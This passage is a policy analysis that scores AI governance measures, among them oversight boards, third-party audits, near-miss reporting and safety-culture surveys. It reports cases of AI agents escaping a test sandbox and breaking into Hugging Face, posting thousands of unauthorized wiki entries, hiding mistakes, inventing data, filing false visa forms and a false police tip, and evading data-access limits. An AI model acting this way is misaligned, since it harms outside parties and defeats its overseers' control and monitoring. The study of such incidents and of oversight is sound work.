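Anthropic gives outsiders power over its board but not its releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, according to documents the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The seven founders will control 50.1% of shareholder votes through a special class of shares. Lau and colleagues note Anthropic's warning in the filing that public shareholders may therefore have little say in major decisions.

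Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) adds that trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would choose their successors and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

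The trust is therefore strong on appointment and conflicts of interest but weak on day-to-day decisions. If trustees thought a release was reckless, they would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the release could happen first. The main exception is that the trust must approve any risk report that relies on the argument about competitors.

Nobody has yet seen the trust overrule Anthropic's founders on a safety question. If it tried, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and public shareholders could sell. The structure protects the directors from investors who want faster profits, but protects less against a mistake that the founders, directors and staff all share.

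### Audits, standards bodies and embedded examiners

Several proposals from 2026 would put outsiders inside AI companies without setting up a separate board at each one.

| Proposal | Role of the outsiders | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed firms assess the largest developers and refer imminent dangers to the government | Introduced in the House in July |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators assess models and report imminent risks | Circulated to a few congressional offices in October |
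| White House accord | External auditors examine companies and an independent committee reviews their findings | Six companies signed a voluntary agreement in September |
| Industry standards body | Tests models before release | Companies were discussing it in September |
| Embedded examiners | Work inside a company with access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit them in September |

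The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a licensed firm that judges whether their safety measures are good enough.

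Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the IVO would have strong access but no veto. It could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would have to disclose any serious limits on its access. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so executives couldn't soften the report before officials saw it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A first emergency order would last up to 45 days, and violations could cost a company $10 million a day.

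The weak point is that the developer chooses the IVO. The bill requires licensed firms to be independent of the AI industry, and an IVO can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. The government could prevent this by assigning firms to developers.

The bill also defines adequate safety loosely. It would accept a model's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a model to produce $500 billion in benefits and estimates a 10% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Few people would accept a 10% chance of such a disaster from a chemical plant, however profitable it was.

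Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it would cover a handful of powerful developers and spare startups. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports parts of the bill, and this is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

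The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, including auditing and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

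Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers in January, but the shape of any AI legislation remains unclear. If the bill doesn't pass before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes requiring embedded reviewers immediately and giving a commission six months to work out the rest.

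Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to act. Officials could ask a federal court to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. The White House would find it harder to pressure a judge than a cabinet secretary, but a court case could take too long to prevent the harm. After safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds, according to Lau and colleagues' October roundup.

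Gadinis doesn't want to give federal officials this power at all. His model is accounting, in which a private board writes the standards and auditors check whether companies follow them. The board's members work full-time, give up their ties to accounting firms and draw their salaries from a foundation they don't control. Government regulators can veto appointments to the board. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers.

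An independent standards board could resist political pressure, but someone would still have to enforce its standards. Accounting standards are binding because regulators and stock exchanges require companies to use them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need other tools, such as mandatory repairs and clear responsibilities, to change what companies do. A standards body that AI companies fund and can leave would have the same problem as an oversight board that the chief executive can dismiss.

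Outsiders are also limited in what they can establish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of confidence in an audit. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now they recommend the second level for the leading developers, with more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. They also want a body that audits the auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

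Embedded examiners could partly make up for weak tests. An examiner who sits in on meetings can hear engineers' doubts that are later left out of the final report. Working so closely with staff could also make examiners sympathetic to them, so companies should rotate examiners. Examiners would be most useful if they reported to an oversight board, which could then use current information when deciding whether to exercise its veto.

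### The ratings

All eight scores are judgments about the versions in the first table.

| Scale | Oversight board | Investigation board |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–4) |
| Reversibility | 3 (1–3) | 1 (1–2) |
| Mechanism | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–3) |
| Evidence | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–2) |

Five board members who each work one day a week would fill one full-time post. With four staff and two company employees to prepare material, the oversight board would need about seven posts. That staffing alone would score 3 for cost, but the board scores 2 because it would sometimes hold a release for more than two weeks. If it regularly held releases for months, it would score 1.

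A 40-person investigation board works out to about 3.3 full-time staff for each of the twelve developers with a published framework, whoever funds it. If each developer also had one investigation a year that took up half the working time of ten employees for three months, that would add about 1.3, for a total of about 4.6. This rounds to five, which earns a 3, and the board wouldn't delay releases. The total would be lower if serious incidents were rarer and took less work to investigate, but higher if a single one occupied a hundred engineers.

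Reversibility conflicts with independence. The oversight board gets a 3 for reversibility because the company can abolish it after six months, but executives could use the threat of abolition to influence its decisions. Writing the board into the company's charter would make it more independent but lower its reversibility score to 1. The investigation board gets a 1 because only a change in the law could end it, though Congress could include an expiry date, which would justify a 2.

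An oversight board works only if its members learn about a danger in time, decide to stop the company and enforce that decision. OpenAI's board failed at the last step in 2023, when it removed the chief executive but could not make the removal last, so a strict rater could give a 1. The score is 2 because that board was not trying to delay a model, and because OpenAI's present committee has a specific power over releases. A rater who expects employees to accept a delayed model more readily than a fired chief executive could give a 3.

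An investigation board needs to learn about an incident, get reliable records, find the cause and persuade companies to change. Each step is plausible, and OpenAI has tightened its safeguards after incidents. The last step is the most doubtful. Nobody has tested whether an AI developer would accept an expensive recommendation that it could legally refuse. A rater might give a 2 because the board would learn mainly from accidents, and the first catastrophic one could happen without smaller ones to warn of it.

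The evidence for oversight boards comes mostly from medicine. Monitoring committees have stopped trials in which patients were dying, but they had clear comparisons and the backing of a regulator. A rater who gives most weight to those trials could defend a 3, while one who considers NASA's panel and BP's directors closer to an AI company would give a 1. The investigation board gets a 2 because particular repairs can be traced to the NTSB's findings, but nobody has isolated the board's effect on accident rates. A rater who requires a measured effect would give it a 1.

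## Scoring near-miss reporting

An investigation board usually starts work after people have died, although an earlier near miss may have given warning. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood how low they could safely fly and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

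Near-miss reporting should get warnings to everyone who needs them. In the version rated here, any employee or contractor of an AI developer can report a near miss or an incident, because the person who notices something strange often can't tell which it is. Reports go to a small team outside research and product, which removes names before anyone else sees the reports. The company promises in writing not to punish honest mistakes that people report within ten days. The team decides within three working days whether to investigate, and every repair gets an owner and a deadline. Within 30 days of finishing an investigation, the team tells other developers what it learned, leaving out dangerous details and trade secrets. No law requires any of this. Once a year, a named person outside research and product decides whether to continue the practice.

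### How a report becomes a repair

The best-known example of near-miss reporting is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. Such reporting can prevent an accident only if someone notices a problem and reports it, and other people then sort the reports, investigate, fix the cause and share the lesson.

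Near misses are harder to notice at an AI developer than in a cockpit. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace often finds out at once because a controller calls, but a model may do something it shouldn't during one of thousands of test runs that nobody is watching. The company therefore needs automatic monitors that file reports in the same system that employees use.

People then have to be willing to report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes flying into airspace that a controller had told him to avoid, because another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. Nothing happened, but he reported it to NASA, which would protect his identity and had no power to punish him. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives any fine or suspension.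 The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

An AI developer needs two promises of this kind, because its employees fear their employer, and the employer fears regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

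OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how easily employees can lose confidence in reporting. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe Wang will hesitate to report their own mistakes.

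At ASRS, analysts with long experience as pilots or controllers read each report, and they can call the reporter for details before removing the reporter's name. Sorting well is difficult because so few reports matter. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a year, ten of which reveal a way a catastrophe could happen. If analysts flag nine of those ten but also flag 5% of the other 990, they will send about 59 reports for investigation. Investigators will find nothing important in about 85% of those and may stop looking carefully.

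An investigation should find out why a model misbehaved as well as what it did. METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for whatever rewarded the behavior. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

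ASRS sends warnings to the FAA, airports or manufacturers and publishes lessons in a newsletter and a public database, but it can't order repairs. A developer's reporting team has the same limitation if executives control the engineers' time, so the version rated here requires each repair to have an owner and a deadline.

### What hospitals and airlines have learned

*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in hospitals. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors and provided no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined what changed after hospitals introduced reporting. Some hospitals had improved particular procedures, but there was little evidence that patients did better or that managers had dealt with deeper causes.

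Stavropoulou and colleagues thought reporting could be more effective if hospitals defined incidents clearly and let clinical teams, rather than a central department, run the system. An AI developer would have to weigh this advice against the need for independence. A central team can protect a reporter from an angry manager, but the engineers who built a system are more likely to understand why it failed. A sensible compromise is for the central team to receive the reports and ask engineers to help investigate each one.

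*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each of the American airlines it studied with itself over time, from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after earlier accidents, both their own and those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger.

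Reporting should add the most value when the danger is easy to overlook, since a crew that has just put out an engine fire already knows that something went wrong. Airlines failed to learn from exactly those easily overlooked near misses, which is discouraging for anyone designing a reporting system. However, the study measured how airlines responded to events, not how many accidents they would have had without any reporting system.

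One reason for the failure may be that people mistake good luck for good management. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and far above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier course because the danger seemed smaller to them.

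The missions were imaginary, and people may be more careful with real ones. But an AI developer could easily make the same mistake when a model leaves its test environment and harms nobody. A report should therefore describe the worst thing that could plausibly have happened and identify the safeguard or lucky timing that prevented it.

### The close approaches near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB then examined records from October 2021 through December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

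The data existed, but nobody had used it to keep the helicopters away from the airliners. The NTSB blamed the airspace design, FAA and Army safety oversight, air traffic control procedures, and collision-avoidance technology (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Thousands of safe landings probably made the arrangement look safe. An official may take 15,214 events for normal traffic, but 85 very close ones might have seemed urgent if they had reached someone with the authority to move the helicopter route.

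Even a disaster didn't guarantee that the safety problems would be fully fixed. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, but by late July 2026 the House and Senate had passed different safety bills without agreeing on a final version.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents in the test gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they reached some private data. The Decoder reported that credentials on four other platforms were also exposed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

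The AI attack on Hugging Face was an incident rather than a near miss by the definitions used here, because the agents breached safeguards and harmed another company. The dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) show that OpenAI was slow to notice.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack peaks |
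| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own test until a week after the peak ended. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

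OpenAI had already detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That month, METR also published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had left their test environments. Such signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, but developers had many smaller events to learn from before July, as the FAA had at Reagan airport.

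The version of near-miss reporting rated here might have helped. OpenAI's executives could dismiss their employees' warning about monitoring, whereas a formal report would have required a decision about whether to investigate. If the investigation confirmed the problem, the repair would have needed an owner and a deadline, though executives could still have set that deadline several months away.

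### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment, though METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but after the researchers pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them more records.

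The researchers could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not examine OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They could therefore explain a great deal about the agents, but not why the company had failed to notice them or whether the repairs would prevent another attack.

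METR also worried, as any investigator who needs an invitation would, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

Employees who work with outsiders also need protection. According to Koch, Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. Either way, a company that wants outside investigations should put in writing what its staff may tell investigators.

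### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency services office, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED attributes this to the law's focus on actual harm and its exclusion of certain safety evaluations.

The exclusion may not have covered OpenAI's test, because it applies to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. An official could have raised this question, but would still have needed to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

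According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators revised the bill to require actual harm for some categories of incident. Such a rule excludes most near misses by design. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm.

A duty to report wouldn't have revealed the Hugging Face attack any sooner, because the 15-day period starts when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI went public the day after it found the evidence. The duty could have made more difference to an event that OpenAI kept quiet. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts in May on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

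OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published their findings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki posts don't clearly fit either category. A duty to report failures of control, whether or not they hurt anyone, would have clearly covered the posts.

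### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary process, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more cases. The models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to public websites. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased models or training runs, so customers would have had little chance of discovering them.

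According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. The company puts each case on one of three tracks. It aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organizations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

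The deadlines are ambitious, and OpenAI says it leans toward disclosure when it is unsure how much a case matters. But the company decides what qualifies, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to senior leaders, who may have approved the test that went wrong. A stronger process would let the employee appeal to an oversight board.

The targets measure how quickly OpenAI publishes, so they also miss any delay in noticing an incident. OpenAI said the six reports covered behavior it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, more than four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed that incident.

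Anthropic had a similar delay. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups its cases into four kinds, including unwanted submissions to real websites and getting around limits on data access. Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each affected government agency and briefed the White House.

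*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases. Between May and August, a model that was supposed to complete a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A stricter reporting deadline would therefore have shortened the delay by at most a couple of weeks, while better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

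Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That is useful to know, but Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest it may also reassure people too much. If a model can send a false tip about a murder, a later tip could lead to an arrest.

### Sharing lessons beyond one company

Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the developers were using the agreement.

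The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has since proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), mainly for security incidents. Participating organizations would run it, and governments and standards bodies could only observe. Accascina supports the idea but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body that neither punishes reporters nor competes with them. He also wants lessons to be public by default, because people outside the member companies build AI too.

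A reader, Justin Flores, replied that controllers can see aircraft on radar even if pilots report nothing, whereas an exchange for AI would depend on what companies chose to reveal. This is a serious weakness, but one disclosure can still lead to others. Flores wrote that Anthropic hadn't been checking its logs before OpenAI's announcement on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic published a report on incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. If Flores is right, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find problems it had missed, which is the purpose of sharing.

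The federal government began building its own system in October. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

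Those practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises the limits its operator set. The action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and companies can report both to the three agencies. The practices also cover tamper-resistant logs, analysis of causes, and stronger controls before a system resumes work. The Hugging Face and wiki cases would probably both have qualified.

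These definitions suit near misses much better than California's do. But the Pentagon buys AI and can choose between suppliers, so a developer may hesitate to tell its officials candidly about a failure. A civilian agency that neither buys models nor punishes companies would have a role closer to NASA's.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, makes seven recommendations to governments. The right-hand column is a judgment about how each might have affected the events of 2026.

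| Recommendation | Possible effect in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Regulators could have seen warnings before July |
| Include training, testing and internal use | California couldn't have excluded an attack because it began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | OpenAI couldn't have limited METR to 18 days of activity |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose agents they were |
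| Specify which data developers must keep | METR might have had more complete records |
| Test safe harbors, which limit penalties for early and candid reports | OpenAI might have disclosed the wiki posts before outsiders did |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would have checked its repairs |

The first recommendation would do little without the last, because regulators could collect thousands of near-miss reports and leave the causes in place, as happened at Reagan airport. The number of reports should be manageable. If each of the twelve developers with a published framework sent 1,000 a year, the total would be 12,000, far fewer than ASRS receives.

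### Lawsuits and secrets

A good incident report records what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so this is a real concern. If reports become evidence against a company, its lawyers may tell employees to write less down, and the company will learn less from its mistakes.

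Full immunity would go too far, because the victims of an attack might lose compensation. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after so many failures of containment. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court, as American law does with the NTSB's conclusions, while still letting plaintiffs demand the original logs and question engineers. Companies should get this protection only if they preserve the evidence, report the problem before outsiders discover it, and finish repairing it.

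Security is a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment, because a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it before others have fixed the same weakness. But many lessons don't need that much detail. For example, advice to check the servers that other departments run when mapping a sandbox's connections could help every developer without revealing how to enter any particular system.

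Companies will sometimes need to delay sharing even a general lesson. Accascina argues that such exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and that the company involved shouldn't be the only judge. A 90-day limit, which an outsider could extend, would give engineers time for most repairs and make it hard to suppress an awkward report.

### The ratings

These eight scores are judgments. In the mandatory version, the law requires developers to report serious near misses and incidents to a government office that can demand evidence and check repairs. The law also protects companies and employees who report honestly, and fines companies that conceal events.

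| Scale | Voluntary reporting | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–3) |
| Reversibility | 4 (3–5) | 1 (1–2) |
| Mechanism | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–3) |
| Evidence | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–2) |

**Cost.** Writing and sorting 1,000 reports would take less than one full-time post. If each of the 59 investigations took two people a week, and half led to repairs that took an engineer three weeks, the investigations and repairs would add about 4.5 posts. Writing up lessons would take another half a post, bringing the total to between five and six. A rater who thinks the company should make the repairs anyway could leave them out of the total and give a 4. A report that forced the company to pause a training run for more than two weeks would justify a 2. Mandatory reporting adds legal work and correspondence with officials, so a 4 is no longer plausible.

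**Reversibility.** Near-miss reporting scores 4. A manager could close the system within a quarter, and the yearly review makes it less likely to survive out of habit, but the company would also have to withdraw from its arrangement with other developers and would still owe protection to people who had already reported. A purely internal system could get a 5. If the company wrote the practice into its published framework under SB 53, a 3 would be fairer. Mandatory reporting would score lower still because only a change in the law could end it, though an expiry date would justify a 2.

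**Mechanism.** Several steps have worked at AI developers, which have investigated events, published accounts of them and strengthened safeguards. But OpenAI's monitoring missed the July attack for days, and its executives dismissed a specific warning from employees, so a strict rater could give a 1. The score is 2 because those employees had no formal system that required an investigation or set a deadline. A rater who thinks such a system would have changed the executives' response could give a 3. The most doubtful step is whether a company would make an expensive repair after an event that harmed nobody.

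Mandatory reporting scores 3 because an official could ask whether the company had made the repair, and executives couldn't close the matter alone. The FAA's record at Reagan airport shows that officials can overlook warnings too, so a 2 is defensible. A law that required reports without protecting the employees who made them would also score 2, because they might report less.

Madsen and colleagues found that airlines had fewer accidents after obvious near misses, which could support a score of 3 for evidence. But they didn't test reporting systems, and Stavropoulou and colleagues found little sign that hospital reporting improved patients' outcomes. A rater who wants evidence about the reporting system itself could give a 1.

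The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from Denmark, which in 2001 required air traffic controllers to report incidents but protected them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control provider, wrote that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This shows that a legal duty to report doesn't have to discourage reporting, but it doesn't show that the reports prevented accidents, so the score is no higher than 2.

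## Scoring safety-culture surveys

A developer that receives few near-miss reports may have few near misses, or its employees may be afraid to report them. A safety-culture survey could help the board tell the difference, because it also goes to employees who have decided not to report near misses.

In the version rated here, an outside firm invites all of a developer's technical staff, including contractors, to answer 30 questions anonymously once a year. The firm keeps the individual answers and sends the results to the board of directors, with separate figures for each group in which at least ten people replied. The board then has 60 days to tell employees what it will change. Nobody's pay depends on the scores, and the company doesn't publish them. After each survey, the chair of the board decides whether to pay for another.

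Supporters claim that low scores predict accidents and that acting on the scores prevents accidents. These claims need different evidence, because a score can predict accidents even if raising it would not prevent them.

### From answers to a score

Most surveys ask people how strongly they agree with a list of statements, often on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied a survey of American nuclear plants with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals." The table shows how one engineer at an AI developer might answer four similar statements.

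| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I can report my own mistakes without being punished | 6 | 6 |
| In my team, safety takes priority over release dates | 5 | 5 |
| Managers act on the safety concerns that staff raise | 3 | 3 |
| I know of a serious safety problem that nobody is fixing | 6 | 2 |

Agreeing with the last statement is a bad sign, so the firm subtracts the answer from 8. The engineer's average is 4, the middle of the scale. The team's score is the average of its members' scores.

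An average can hide the most important answers. If all ten members of a team give a score of 5, the team's average is 5. The average is also 5 if eight members give a 6 and two give a 1, but those two may know about a serious danger. The firm should therefore show the board how the answers were spread.

Some survey statements are useless because nearly everyone agrees with them. Nuclear workers gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements about their personal responsibility for safety, such as "It is my job to raise concerns." Morrow and colleagues found that these answers were not clearly related to most measures of plant performance. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that even their specially designed safety-culture scale did not distinguish between groups of plant workers they expected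 to differ.

### Do low scores predict accidents?

Researchers usually measure the relationship between survey scores and accidents with a correlation, a number between -1 and 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accidents that is associated with scores, so a correlation of -0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variation.

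Suppose 100 sites take a safety-culture survey, and their scores have a correlation of -0.2 with accidents. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 28 of the 50 sites with lower scores will have more accidents than the typical site, compared with about 22 of the 50 sites with higher scores. An inspector who can visit only half the sites would do slightly better by choosing the sites with lower scores than by choosing at random, but would still miss many of the dangerous ones.

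Most surveys of safety culture really measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive their employer's safety policies and practices. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety, many of which measured safety climate. When researchers compared teams or organizations, the correlation between climate and accidents was -0.39, which accounts for 15% of the variance in accidents. For individuals, it was only -0.14, or 2% of the variance. One person's answers depend partly on temperament, and differences in temperament tend to average out across a team.

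These correlations don't prove that surveys predict anything, because an accident can lower the score. People who have just seen a colleague break an arm will probably think less of their employer's safety practices. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, and Christian and colleagues warned that this limited what they could say about causes.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, compared studies that measured injuries after the survey with studies that measured them before it. For groups of workers, survey scores had a correlation of -0.24 with later injuries and -0.29 with earlier ones. Surveys therefore predict injuries to some extent, but injuries predict survey scores at least as well. The predictions also got worse as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a yearly survey may be out of date well before the next one.

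Beus and colleagues found that employees' views of how committed managers were to safety predicted later injuries best, with a correlation of -0.30. But many surveys included questions about how dangerous the job was. These strengthened the correlation but revealed little about management, since a job like firefighting is dangerous even in a well-run department. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by asking staff whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, because employees disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with how their company handles safety.

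Surveys that predict minor injuries may not predict disasters. In the only two samples that counted just the more serious injuries, survey scores had a correlation of -0.08 with later injuries. Those samples covered 50 groups, too few to show that surveys can't predict serious injuries, but the result doesn't support using them to predict catastrophes.

The nuclear survey is more relevant to AI developers because it covered complicated technical work in which a rare accident could harm the public. In summer 2010, 2,876 people at 63 sites gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. Sites with higher scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year, with a correlation of -0.37, but some of those shutdowns happened before the survey. For shutdowns in the following year, the correlation was -0.27, so survey scores accounted for 7% of the variance. With only 63 sites, the true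 correlation for the following year could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.02 to -0.49.

Sites with low scores also had more complaints to the regulator in the following year, many of them probably from employees who had lost confidence in their managers. But the scores had no statistically significant association with the rate of ordinary workplace accidents in either year. Perhaps surveys mainly predict the kinds of problems their questions cover, and the questions in this one covered nuclear safety rather than workplace hazards such as falls from ladders. An AI developer should therefore ask employees about monitoring, testing and release decisions instead of general satisfaction at work.

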